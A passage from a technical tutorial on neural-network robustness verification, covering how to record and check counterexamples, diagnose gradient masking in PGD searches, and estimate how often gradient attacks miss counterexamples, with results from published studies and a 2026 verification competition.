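The middle class covers outputs that miss the required condition by at most 10⁻⁴. Such an answer earns full points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise a tool that reported the property as true. This compromise allows for small differences between programs without treating a doubtful counterexample as evidence that another tool's proof is wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule cannot settle every borderline case, because the reference program also rounds.

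Some tools have their own similar tolerance. zhouxingshi's configuration file for α,β-CROWN, *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml*, sets an attack tolerance of 0.0001 for networks that predict power flows and turns on an output check in ONNX Runtime. Outside the competition, the final check should use a tolerance of zero.

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an undecided one earns nothing. Submitting a doubtful counterexample therefore raises the expected score only if it has a more than 93.75% chance of being correct. This is a good incentive to check every candidate before reporting it.

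The tool Agate produced invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug in the code that processed them after the search, according to its developer, David Shriver. Its 955 incorrect results outweighed its 254 correct proofs, and it finished last with a score of zero. The search had already finished by that stage, so the bug may have spoiled many genuine counterexamples. Reading each finished file back in and running the network on it would have exposed the problem. Shriver has since fixed the bug and extended the tests.

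### What to record

Someone who wants to confirm a counterexample does not need to repeat the search. They need:

- the exact network file, with a checksum that identifies it, and any preprocessing of the input
- the target label and the lower and upper limit of every coordinate, or the original input and ε
- the counterexample itself, at full precision
- the scores and the margin, with the number format, software versions and hardware that produced them

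If someone else gets a different result, comparing the scores helps to find the cause. A gap of 10⁻⁶ suggests rounding, while a gap of 0.5 suggests that they used a different network or preprocessing.

To repeat the search, others also need the function it minimised, the step rule and schedule, the number of steps and restarts, the method of choosing starting points and the random seed. The record should include which restart and step found the counterexample. If 63 of 64 restarts failed, a colleague who runs fewer restarts could easily miss it.

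Reusing the seed may not reproduce a run exactly. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which can slightly change the computed gradient. If that changes the sign of a gradient component near zero, a sign step moves that component of the input a full step in the opposite direction. α,β-CROWN has a setting, off by default, that forces deterministic algorithms, which MathWorks describes as slower but easier to reproduce.

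When a search finds nothing, its settings are the main evidence because there is no counterexample to check. The record should then include the lowest margin from each restart and the size of the gradients during the search, since the interpretation of a final margin of 0.4 depends on whether the search was still moving or never left its starting point.

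## Finding out why a search came back empty

When a search finds no counterexample, either the network is robust on the region or the search missed a counterexample. The final result alone is not enough to tell which. In the example network with margin F(x) = 1 − 3·max(x − 1, 0), a search of the region from −1 to 1, starting at x = 0, ends with a margin of 1 and a gradient of zero, and the property holds throughout the region. A search of the region from −1 to 2 from the same starting point ends with the same values, even though every input from 4/3 to 2 is a counterexample.

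Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients vanish or mislead the search even though counterexamples exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found it in seven of nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily causes masking. Training can also cause masking unintentionally, and a search can fail on a network with good gradients because of poor search settings or a bug.

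| Cause of failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The loss saturates | Large margin, tiny gradient | Minimise the margin, or rescale the scores |
| A layer is flat or has jumps | Gradient exactly zero or undefined | Replace the layer's derivative in the backward pass |
| Gradients are random or noisy | Gradients at the same point, or at very close points, disagree | Average many gradients before each step |
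| The gradients of the two scores oppose each other | Raising the competing score alone works better than lowering the margin | Search on one score first, then on the margin |
| The run ends too early or in a poor local minimum | Margin still falling at the end, or very different results from different starts | More steps, restarts or a different function |
| The program has a bug | Failure on a network with a known answer | Correct the program and repeat that test |

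### Gradients that vanish or do not exist

The gradient of cross-entropy is close to zero when the target label scores far above the others. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) measured this effect on a small CIFAR-10 network by attacking each test image with a single gradient-sign step of size 8/255 and comparing the successful attacks with the failed ones.

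| Average over images | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0643 | 0.0011 |
| Length of the gradient | 2.07 | 0.034 |
| Lead of the top score over the second | 7.20 | 18.73 |

These averages do not prove masking, because a network could also have a large margin at an input where it is robust. Lee and Chandrakasan's second experiment is more informative. The single step had left 14.04% of the images correctly labelled, and they attacked those images again by raising the probability of the second most likely label. Where the network is confident, this is almost the same as lowering a pairwise difference, so the gradient doesn't vanish. After the second attack, 3.08% of all the images kept their correct label, so more than three quarters of the single step's failures came from the loss.

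Nobody had designed this network as a defence or tried to hide its gradients. Saturation can also distort comparisons between ordinary networks. Under one PGD attack, a network 16 times as wide as another seemed 10.14 percentage points more robust. After Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for saturation and for kinks in the network, the difference was 0.41 points.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, has a layer with jumps that turns each pixel into a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes in brightness leave the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Its developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a network on counterexamples found by a search, and reported 80% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth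 ramp in the backward pass, extending the straight-through estimator to other functions. Robust accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding had made the network less robust, probably because it weakened the search used in training.

Rounding can destroy a gradient even when every operation is smooth. Tramèr and colleagues studied a group of networks whose combined output passed through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and a second logarithm before reaching the attack's loss. They removed the unnecessary operations and switched to a margin loss, which cut robust accuracy from a reported 57% to below 20%. Searching separately for each competing label, with five starts per label and a test at every step, brought robust accuracy below 5%.

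### Random and jagged gradients

Some defences randomly change the input or the network on each run. A single gradient then reflects only one random draw and may be a poor guide to the next. Averaging gradients over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation, reduces this noise. If single-draw gradients have standard deviation s, the average of T of them has standard deviation s/√T, so 25 draws reduce the noise to a fifth. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had dismissed a search over many of these random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such a search and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

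When a defence is random, the search has to average over that randomness before each step. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence that blends every input with randomly chosen images. Its developers tested it by running several searches with unstable gradients and averaging the resulting altered images, and they measured about 57% robust accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the gradient at each step, robust accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network had without the defence.

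Randomness also makes it less clear what counts as a counterexample. Tramèr and colleagues found that one random classifier mislabelled unaltered images 5–10% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, a search that runs the classifier once per step has a 99.4% chance of getting a wrong label within 100 steps, even if it makes no progress. For two random defences, Athalye and colleagues also counted successes under a stricter rule that required a wrong label in ten out of ten evaluations.

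A network without randomness can have equally unhelpful gradients. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which outputs are kept, so the scores jump, and the gradient describes only the small region around the current point where the same outputs are kept. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points around the current input. This search reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained version from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

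*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes an automatic test for both kinds of noise. The test evaluates the loss at 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 of an input, and raises an alarm if the loss changes by at least 10% on average.

### Scores that pull in opposite directions

The margin can fall because the target score falls or because a competing score rises. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a search can fail when lowering the target score and raising the competing score require moving in opposite directions, and the larger gradient points the wrong way. One example, on the region from −2 to 2, has a target score that is linear between −0.5 and 0.5 and constant on either side, and a competing score of 0.5 − 1.5x.

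| Input x | Target score | Competing score | Pairwise difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | −2.5 | 3.5 |

At x = 0, the target score falls by 2 per unit to the right and the competing score falls by 1.5, so the pairwise difference has a slope of −0.5. A search that minimizes this difference moves right to the local minimum at 0.5. A search that only raises the competing score moves left and, with steps of 0.1, reaches a counterexample at −1.7 on its seventeenth step. It could switch back to the pairwise difference anywhere to the left of −0.5. Random restarts would also work, because three eighths of the region lies to the left of −0.5.

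Ma and colleagues' attack starts each run by either raising the highest competing score or lowering the target score, alternating between restarts. It then minimises the full margin. On six of the 17 defences they tested, it lowered robust accuracy by over two points more than the best other single attack did. Raising only the competing score for a whole run beat minimising the margin on four networks with strongly opposed gradients, but did worse on one with ordinary adversarial training.

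Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as a major cause. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct label a probability below 1 and to share the rest among the other labels. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, tested its effect on CIFAR-10 networks trained on one-step attacks from noisy starting points. Increasing only the smoothing raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 0% to about 75%. The effect was much smaller when they trained on ten-step attacks instead.

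Naseer and colleagues attribute the rise to masking and offer a proof that smoothing always weakens the gradients used in training. The proof fails for confident networks. When a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the training gradient for that label's score has size 0.01 without smoothing and 0.74 if smoothing lowers the target probability to 0.25. The measured rise does not depend on the proof, but what causes it remains unclear.

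### Short runs, poor minima and bugs

A search may come back empty because it took too few steps. One defence trained several networks to disagree with each other, and its developers tested it with ten steps of ε/10, although crossing the box takes twenty. Tramèr and colleagues improved the search in stages.

| Change to the search | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original search | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
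| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three restarts | 7% |
| An attack that starts from misclassified images | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

Running the search for more than 250 steps made no difference, so the remaining failures were probably due to poor local minima. The attack that overcame them starts from a misclassified image outside the region and follows the boundary between labels towards the original image.

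Tramèr and colleagues noticed that one paper's PGD attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% of the time with a margin loss. They found that the code omitted the sign operation and used the plain gradient for its steps. At confident inputs, the cross-entropy gradient often had a length of 10⁻⁵ or less. With a step size of 0.01 and a gradient that stayed this small, 100 steps would move a pixel by at most 10⁻⁵, although the region allowed 0.1. The length of the margin's gradient usually varied by no more than a factor of ten, so its steps could still move the pixels.

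A large gap between losses can occur without a bug. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues described earlier, the gap on one network was 39 points. Recording how far the input has moved helps distinguish a search that moved it the wrong way from one that hardly moved it.

A search can also come back empty because of an error in widely used software. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four popular attack libraries returned the last point of a run even when an earlier point was a counterexample. In the original search against k-winners-take-all, this affected 23% of the images.

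A linear classifier is a good test of the program because the formula given earlier gives the exact smallest pairwise difference over the box. If the search doesn't reach that value, it has a bug or unsuitable settings. An undefended network is a useful second test, since the search should succeed on nearly every image.

### First check: plot the margin over the steps

The first check is to plot the current margin, the lowest margin so far, the size of the gradient and the distance from the start over the course of the run. If the margin is flat and the gradient is zero, the search is probably in a flat region or the loss has saturated. If the margin is still falling at the end, the search needs more steps. If it jumps up and down, the cause is probably noise or steps that are too long. If it falls smoothly and then levels off above zero, the search may have reached a local minimum or the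 true minimum, and the plot can't show which.

Pintor and colleagues give a rule for the second case: a run is incomplete if at least 1% of the total improvement in its loss came in the last ten steps. Those ten steps are the whole of a ten-step run, so the rule flags such a run whenever the search made any progress. They also recommend testing for missing and noisy gradients on a small sample, ten images in their case, before attacking the whole test set.

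Another plot shows the loss along the direction of the first gradient. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, followed a CIFAR-10 network as it trained on one-step attacks. Early on, one-step and iterative attacks reached a similar loss at ε = 8/255. By the end, iterative attacks reached a much higher loss, and the loss no longer rose steadily as the single step grew longer. The loss surface had become sharply curved near the training images, so the gradient at an image was a poor guide to the rest of the region around it. A network trained on PGD attacks showed neither effect.

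### Second check: enlarge the region

If the search finds nothing at the intended ε, it can run again with larger values. Success should become more common as ε grows and eventually certain, because a region that covers every possible image contains a counterexample unless the network gives every image the same label. In the one-input example, a search from x = 0 still finds nothing on the region from −100 to 100, which shows that the problem is in the search.

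For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, every region already contains the uniform grey image at ε = 0.5. The network gives grey only one label, so every image with a different correct label has a counterexample. With ten equally common labels, robust accuracy can therefore be at most 10%. The developers of the network group with the double logarithm reported nearly 40% at that radius and took the falling curve as evidence against masking. Tramèr and colleagues recognised that accuracy as a sign of masking.

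This check can also raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues ran searches without a limit on ε against six published robust networks. On five of them, the search failed for two to five of the ten images they tried, and on the sixth it failed for all ten. They concluded that the published evaluations of all six were unreliable, but that conclusion is too strong. A search over all possible images crosses far more bends and local minima than one limited to 8/255. Its failure proves that the method can get stuck somewhere, but it doesn't show that the limited search missed any counterexamples.

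### Third check: search without the gradient

Random sampling needs no gradient. If it finds a counterexample in a region where the gradient search found none, the gradient search needs repair. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more points per region. If 100,000 independent points include no counterexample, then counterexamples fill less than 0.003% of the region, at 95% confidence. In an image region they can fill far less than that, so finding none by sampling is weak evidence that the region has none.

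A stronger method estimates the slope by comparing margins at separate points. In the one-input example, the margin is 1 at x = 0 and 0.4 at x = 1.2, so the average slope is −0.5, whereas backpropagation returns 0. Tramèr and colleagues describe a network with very finely rounded scores. Its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, but these comparisons still work if the points are far enough apart for the rounded scores to differ. But estimating the slope separately for each of 784 pixels takes 785 evaluations per step, so practical methods change many pixels at once in random directions.

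A one-step attack that beats an iterative one is another warning sign, because the iterative attack can take the same first step and should then improve on it.

### Fourth check: borrow counterexamples from another network

Counterexamples for one network often work on another that does the same task, so one check is to run the search on a second network with usable gradients and test the resulting inputs on the first. Lee and Chandrakasan used a second copy of their small network, trained with a penalty on large weights. One-step counterexamples from this copy reduced the original network's accuracy to 13.22%, compared with 14.04% for the direct one-step attack. The difference is small, but an attack that uses the network's own gradients should normally be clearly stronger. A direct PGD attack reduced the original network's accuracy to only 0.24%, so taking more steps would also have exposed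 the problem.

The difference was larger on thermometer encoding, where transferred counterexamples reduced accuracy to 67% and the developers' direct attack reduced it only to 80%. The transferred counterexamples revealed the failure but understated it, since the repaired direct search reduced accuracy to 30%.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. Naseer and colleagues explain that the altered images contain patterns specific to the second network. Their own attack searches on the original network and uses the second only to guide the direction of the search. A simpler option is to start a direct search from the transferred input, which may lie beyond the flat or misleading area around the original image.

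### Fifth check: switch the function

The last check repeats the search with a different loss function. Pintor and colleagues used 100 images each to re-evaluate seven defences whose earlier tests were faulty or incomplete. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The two middle columns show results for AutoAttack's version of PGD, which sets its own step size, with cross-entropy and then the difference-of-logits ratio. The last column shows results after Pintor and colleagues repaired the faults they had diagnosed in the search.

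| Defence | Original search | Cross-entropy | Ratio | Repaired search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector tested without the sign operation | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| Classifier with a rejection label | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
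| JPEG compression (first three columns transferred) | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |

Defensive distillation saturates the softmax, so a search using cross-entropy finds almost no counterexamples, while one using the ratio breaks the defence completely. On the detector, cross-entropy works better than the ratio. On the classifier with a rejection label, inputs unlike the training images get nearly equal scores, which makes the ratio's denominator extremely small. Someone who tried only one of these functions would have badly overestimated the robustness of at least one defence.

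Neither function was enough for the noisy networks, where the repair also required averaging gradients, or for JPEG compression, where the original search had ignored the compression step. The repair for k-winners-take-all was incomplete, since Pintor and colleagues' indicators still flagged problems after it. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced accuracy to nearly 0% on their versions of that defence, using ten times as many samples per step.

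### Networks that pass the checks

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones, attacks with no limit on perturbation size fail, random sampling succeeds, and increasing ε does not raise the success rate. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but later papers treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence did not rely on masking.

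Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, refute that inference using a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights as a counterexample. The defence's developers had found none of the five signs in it. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them at ε = 4/255, with ten steps and five restarts.

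| Network and search | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without noise, ordinary PGD | 50.94% |
| With noise, ordinary PGD | 60.60% |
| With noise, PGD with 25 gradients averaged per step | 44.50% |

The apparent gain of almost ten points became a loss of more than six. The same pattern was weaker on a second type of network (27.24%, 31.07% and 25.90%). Comparing with the noise-free network is useful in itself because it shows whether the added component improves robustness or only obstructs the search. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the list of tests but warn that the longer list may still miss some cases. Ma and colleagues and Naseer and colleagues also report that the usual signs did not reveal the problems they studied.

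Random sampling, gradient-free search, transfer and a new function can each produce an actual counterexample, which proves that the network is not robust in that region. The plot and the enlarged region can only give reason to suspect that the original search missed one. If any of these checks comes back negative, the region may still contain a counterexample that every search so far has missed.

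An investigator can give reasons why a better search is unlikely to find many more counterexamples. Tramèr and colleagues lowered the robust accuracy of a classifier built from adversarially trained detectors from 55% to 37%, and judged a large further drop unlikely. The classifier's simple design gave them no reason to expect gradient masking, and their attack was simple enough to make mistakes unlikely. Increasing the search to 200 steps and ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They stated that this evidence was still empirical.

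## How often gradient search misses counterexamples that exist

Researchers can measure how often a search misses counterexamples only if they have another way to know whether one exists. The best evidence comes from programs that can determine this in every case. Planted counterexamples and comparisons with stronger searches are less informative because neither gives a miss rate for ordinary networks.

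The miss rate is the share of regions with a counterexample in which the search finds none. After a search finds nothing, the relevant figure is instead the share of such searches whose region does contain a counterexample. If 10 of 100 regions contain a counterexample and the search finds counterexamples in 8 of those 10, the miss rate is 20%, but only 2 of the 92 searches that found nothing, or about 2%, missed a counterexample.

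### Measuring misses with an exact verifier

Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves the property or returns a counterexample. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built one by rewriting the network as linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU unit h = max(z, 0) whose input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. It becomes

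h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), with a = 0 or 1

Setting a = 0 forces h to be 0, and a = 1 forces h to equal z. In the one-input example with margin 1 − 3·max(x − 1, 0) on the region from −1 to 2, the unit's input runs from −2 to 1. With a = 0 the margin is 1, and with a = 1 it falls to −2 at x = 2, so the solver returns x = 2 as a counterexample. A network with k units whose inputs can take either sign in the region has up to 2ᵏ cases. However, a unit whose input keeps the same sign throughout the region needs no variable a, and bounds on the outputs rule out many of the remaining cases.

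Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and the verifier on the MNIST test set. For the five combinations of network and radius below, the verifier determined whether each image had a counterexample. The first four networks share one design and were trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The fifth was trained on PGD attacks.

| Network and radius | Wrong without any change | Wrong after PGD | Truly not robust | Miss rate | Empty searches that were wrong |
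|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound-trained, ε = 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% | 0.3% |
| Bound-trained, ε = 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Bound-trained, ε = 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% | 4.0% |
| Bound-trained, ε = 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% | 16% |
| PGD-trained, ε = 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% | 0.8% |

The last two columns are calculated from the other three. The miss rate excludes images that the network already gets wrong, since those need no search. At ε = 0.1, PGD missed about one in nine of the remaining counterexamples, but more than 99% of the images where it found none were robust, because most images were robust overall. At ε = 0.4, about one in six of the images where PGD found no counterexample had one.

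On some larger networks, the verifier ran out of time for a few images, so the miss rates are only minimums. PGD missed at least 34% on a larger bound-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3. On two CIFAR-10 networks, it missed at least 15% at ε = 2/255 and at least 17% at ε = 8/255.

### Counterexamples that only just fit in the region

To find out which counterexamples PGD misses, Tjeng and colleagues calculated the smallest change that would make the network misclassify each image. They grouped the images by the size of this change and recorded how often PGD succeeded from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the change was small, and its success rate fell sharply as the size approached ε.

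If a search ends with a margin g above the smallest one in the region, it misses an existing counterexample exactly when that smallest margin is between −g and 0. When a change much smaller than ε is enough to produce a counterexample, larger changes within the region can usually push the margin well below zero, so an imperfect search still succeeds. When the necessary change is almost ε, the smallest margin is probably only just below zero, and the search has to get very close to it.

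A counterexample near the edge of the region can be easy to find. When the margin is linear, a single sign step reaches its exact minimum over the box, even if that minimum is barely negative. Misses therefore also depend on whether nonlinearity in the margin stops the search early.

Tjeng and colleagues explain the success rate by where PGD starts. With one random start, PGD succeeds if it begins at a point from which descent leads to a counterexample. More restarts should therefore reduce the miss rate, but we can't tell from their data by how much. Four random starts would cut the 43% miss rate at ε = 0.4 to about 3% if each start had a 57% chance of success on every image, but wouldn't reduce it at all if the misses were all on images where no start ever succeeds.

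The networks that a verifier can settle completely are also not a random sample. In the bound-trained network at ε = 0.1, an average of 121 of the 4,804 units were undecided. A PGD-trained network of the same design had 546, and the verifier ran out of time on 3% of its images. Gradient search can miss many counterexamples even when few units can switch. PGD missed 43% of them in the bound-trained network at ε = 0.4, which had an average of 173 undecided units.

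### Fooling two networks at once

Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, report a larger gap, but on a harder task. They wanted to combine networks that rarely make the same mistakes, so they looked for single inputs that two networks both misclassify. They trained ten networks on MNIST and ten on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Each network had one hidden layer of 30 units. For each of the 45 pairs in a dataset, they searched within six different radii of each of 200 images, which makes 108,000 searches in all.

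| Search | Found on MNIST | Found on Fashion-MNIST | Found in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 1,333 | 17,190 | 18,523 |
| Repeated steps, fixed competing labels | 3,886 | 21,245 | 25,131 |
| Repeated steps, any competing label | 5,574 | 22,129 | 27,703 |
| Exact verifier | 16,826 | 33,152 | 49,978 |

The best gradient attack missed 45% of the shared counterexamples that the verifier found (67% on MNIST and 33% on Fashion-MNIST). These figures are close to the true miss rates because only about 1% of the verifier's searches on MNIST pairs timed out.

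The detailed results for five of the MNIST networks can be used to check whether distance to the counterexample explains the misses. Each row below covers 2,000 searches, ten pairs around each of 200 images.

| Radius ε | Verifier found | Best gradient attack found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 47 | 15 | 32% |
| 0.03 | 182 | 57 | 31% |
| 0.04 | 465 | 146 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 827 | 270 | 33% |
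| 0.06 | 1,185 | 409 | 35% |

A counterexample within 0.05 of an image is also within 0.06. At radius 0.06, at least 827 of these regions therefore contained a shared counterexample at least 0.01 inside the edge, but the attack succeeded in only 409 regions. It failed in at least 418 regions that contained such a counterexample, so closeness to the edge cannot explain those failures.

The attack's objective is one likely cause. A shared counterexample needs both networks' margins, F₁ and F₂, to be zero or lower. The attack minimised ELU(F₁) + ELU(F₂), where ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number F into eᶠ − 1, which never falls below −1. Amir and colleagues chose this function to concentrate the search on the network not yet fooled. But margins of −3 and 0.5 give a total of −0.45, while margins of −0.1 and −0.1 give −0.19, so minimising the total favours a point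 where the second network is still right over a shared counterexample. The sum max(F₁, 0) + max(F₂, 0), described earlier for properties with several conditions, does not have this fault.

The attacks were also variants of the fast gradient sign method and its iterated form, which normally start from the original image and run once. The 45% figure is good evidence that a quick adaptation of a standard attack can miss nearly half of the counterexamples that exist, but it is not a good estimate of how many PGD with many restarts would miss on a single network.

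### Planting counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, SoundnessBench, tests whether verifiers ever report a false property as proven. They built counterexamples into the networks, so they knew the properties were false without relying on a verifier. The test required counterexamples that a verifier's preliminary attack would not find.

Each artificial input has 10, 25 or 75 coordinates drawn at random between −1 and 1, and one of two labels chosen at random. Each network has 20 box-shaped regions with a radius ε of 0.2 or 0.5. In ten of them, Zhou and colleagues planted a point that the network was meant to mislabel. They moved every coordinate of the input up or down at random by at least 98% of ε, which puts the point close to a random corner of the box. With 75 coordinates, the box has about 4 × 10²² corners.

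Training then had the conflicting aims of keeping the planted counterexamples and removing any others. At each planted point, the loss was in effect max(0, F + 0.01), where F is the margin. This loss is zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01, so training doesn't widen the lead further, which would make the counterexample easier for attacks to find. Everywhere else, adversarial training removed counterexamples, using PGD with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps. Training on only the newest attack tended to undo the network's robustness to earlier ones, so each update also used attacks from the previous 300 rounds of training.

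Hiding the planted counterexamples required both limiting the wrong label's lead and keeping a long record of past attacks during training. With both in place, the average number hidden per network ranged from 5.8 to 10 out of ten across four test settings. Without the limit, the average was at most 1.2. When training kept only the last one or ten attacks, no counterexamples were hidden.

All 260 planted points in the 26 networks were misclassified. Zhou and colleagues then attacked every region with AutoAttack and PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or up to five million gradient evaluations. They kept the 206 cases in which these attacks found no counterexample.

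The result of 206 out of 260 proves that a small network can contain counterexamples that a very large search misses. The 79% miss rate can't be taken as the rate for gradient search in general, because the training was designed to defeat PGD and the benchmark includes only the cases where it succeeded. The result also doesn't show how often ordinary training produces networks with such counterexamples.

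In two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues estimated the distance from the planted points to the nearest correctly labelled input, measured by the largest change to any coordinate. It averaged 0.00026 in one network and 0.00073 in the other. The first network has 25 inputs and a radius of 0.5. If each pocket of wrong answers there were a cube reaching 0.00026 in every direction, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the region. The real pockets may extend further in some directions, but random sampling has almost no chance of hitting one. Gradients help only if the margin slopes towards the pocket from far enough away, and adversarial training makes that less likely.

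A different search can find a counterexample that one large search missed. On one network, the verifier α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 56% to 67% of the hidden cases, depending on the random seed. Zhou and colleagues attribute this variation to the random starting points of the verifier's PGD attack.

The benchmark also exposed false proofs by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and an older version of Marabou. The first two shared a library that mishandled some average-pooling layers, and its developers have since fixed the bug. When gradient search misses a counterexample and a verifier falsely proves that none exists, the miss goes uncounted, so such bugs can make the miss rates above too low. They cannot make the rates too high as long as someone checks each counterexample by running the network.

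### Comparing one search with a stronger one

When a network is too large for an exact verifier, comparing a weaker search with a stronger one gives a minimum for how often the weaker one misses counterexamples. If the stronger search finds counterexamples in 100 regions and the weaker one succeeds in 80 of them, the weaker one has missed at least 20. The true number may be higher, since both may have missed counterexamples in other regions.

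*Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces a gradient-based search called the interval attack. It calculates bounds on the network's output over an area around the current point, uses them to choose a promising direction, then runs an ordinary gradient attack. On adversarially trained networks, it found on average 47% more violations than PGD, so PGD missed at least about 32% of the violations that existed.

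The one-input example shows why bounds can help where a gradient does not. The margin is flat at x = 0. Over the region from −1 to 2, the straight line from (−1, 0) to (2, 1) lies on or above max(x − 1, 0). Replacing the unit with this line gives a lower bound on the margin of 1 − (x + 1), or −x, which slopes down to the right, towards the counterexamples. Bounds can also mislead, because they may be far below the true margin, so the search still has to test each point on the original network.

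Croce and Hein's search over linear regions, described earlier, shows how close to the permitted radius such misses lie. On one of their networks, the changes found by Carlini and Wagner's attack were on average 2.7% larger than necessary. An attack that overshoots by that much misses a counterexample only if the smallest sufficient change is between about 97% and 100% of the permitted radius. The largest overshoot was about 45%, which widens that range to between 69% and 100%. These results fit the pattern that Tjeng and colleagues found, in which most misses were close to the permitted radius and a few were well inside it.

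### Results from the 2026 competition

The 2026 verification competition compared many searches on the same problems. Ladner and colleagues report that, in the main track, α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 1,161. SuperSimple, the minimal PGD-based tool, found 1,007, or 85% of α,β-CROWN's total. The black-box tool SobolBox found 355.

Miss rates are hard to infer from these totals alone, and the results for individual benchmarks are more informative. SuperSimple appears in the results of only 17 benchmarks and SobolBox in only 11, and one benchmark accounts for 662 of the winner's 1,182 counterexamples.

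| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 662 | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| Malware classification | 29 | 27 | 29 | not entered |
| Distorted digits | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 38 | 39 | 35 | not entered |
| Logic formulas | 50 | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| Power-flow prediction | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| SoundnessBench 2026 | 45 | 39 | 0 | not entered |

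On the first three benchmarks, PGD found as many counterexamples as any tool did. Following gradients was a large advantage on the sentence classifiers, even though they have only 30 inputs. SobolBox, which doesn't use gradients, found fewer than a third as many counterexamples there as SuperSimple, which does, and both ran on the same type of processor. On another benchmark, whose networks have just two inputs, SobolBox found all 12 known counterexamples without gradients.

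SuperSimple found none of the six known counterexamples in the power-flow benchmark. The benchmark's designers had adjusted the properties until a simple PGD attack no longer refuted them, so any remaining counterexamples were likely to be hard for PGD to find. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how often PGD fails on power-flow networks in general.

The vision-transformer benchmark used a much larger filter, the search of 1,000 restarts described earlier, and this time no tool found a counterexample in any of the 200 regions. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them robust. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200. If those proofs are correct, the filter missed no counterexamples. They may be wrong, though, since Zhou and colleagues mention that Marabou once wrongly reported 100% on the same benchmark. Even so, the 123 proofs are good evidence that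 when a large PGD search finds no counterexample in an ordinary adversarially trained network, it can be right most of the time.

The 2026 version of SoundnessBench has 60 properties on two new networks. PGD alone again found nothing, but α,β-CROWN refuted 45 properties and Vibecheck refuted 39. Other tools refuted between 0 and 14 each. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, which may have helped its tool, though that does not explain Vibecheck's result. Some other methods can evidently find counterexamples that are hidden from PGD, even within a few minutes per property. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, so Vibecheck scored higher on this benchmark despite finding fewer counterexamples.

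### Why some networks must defeat any fast search

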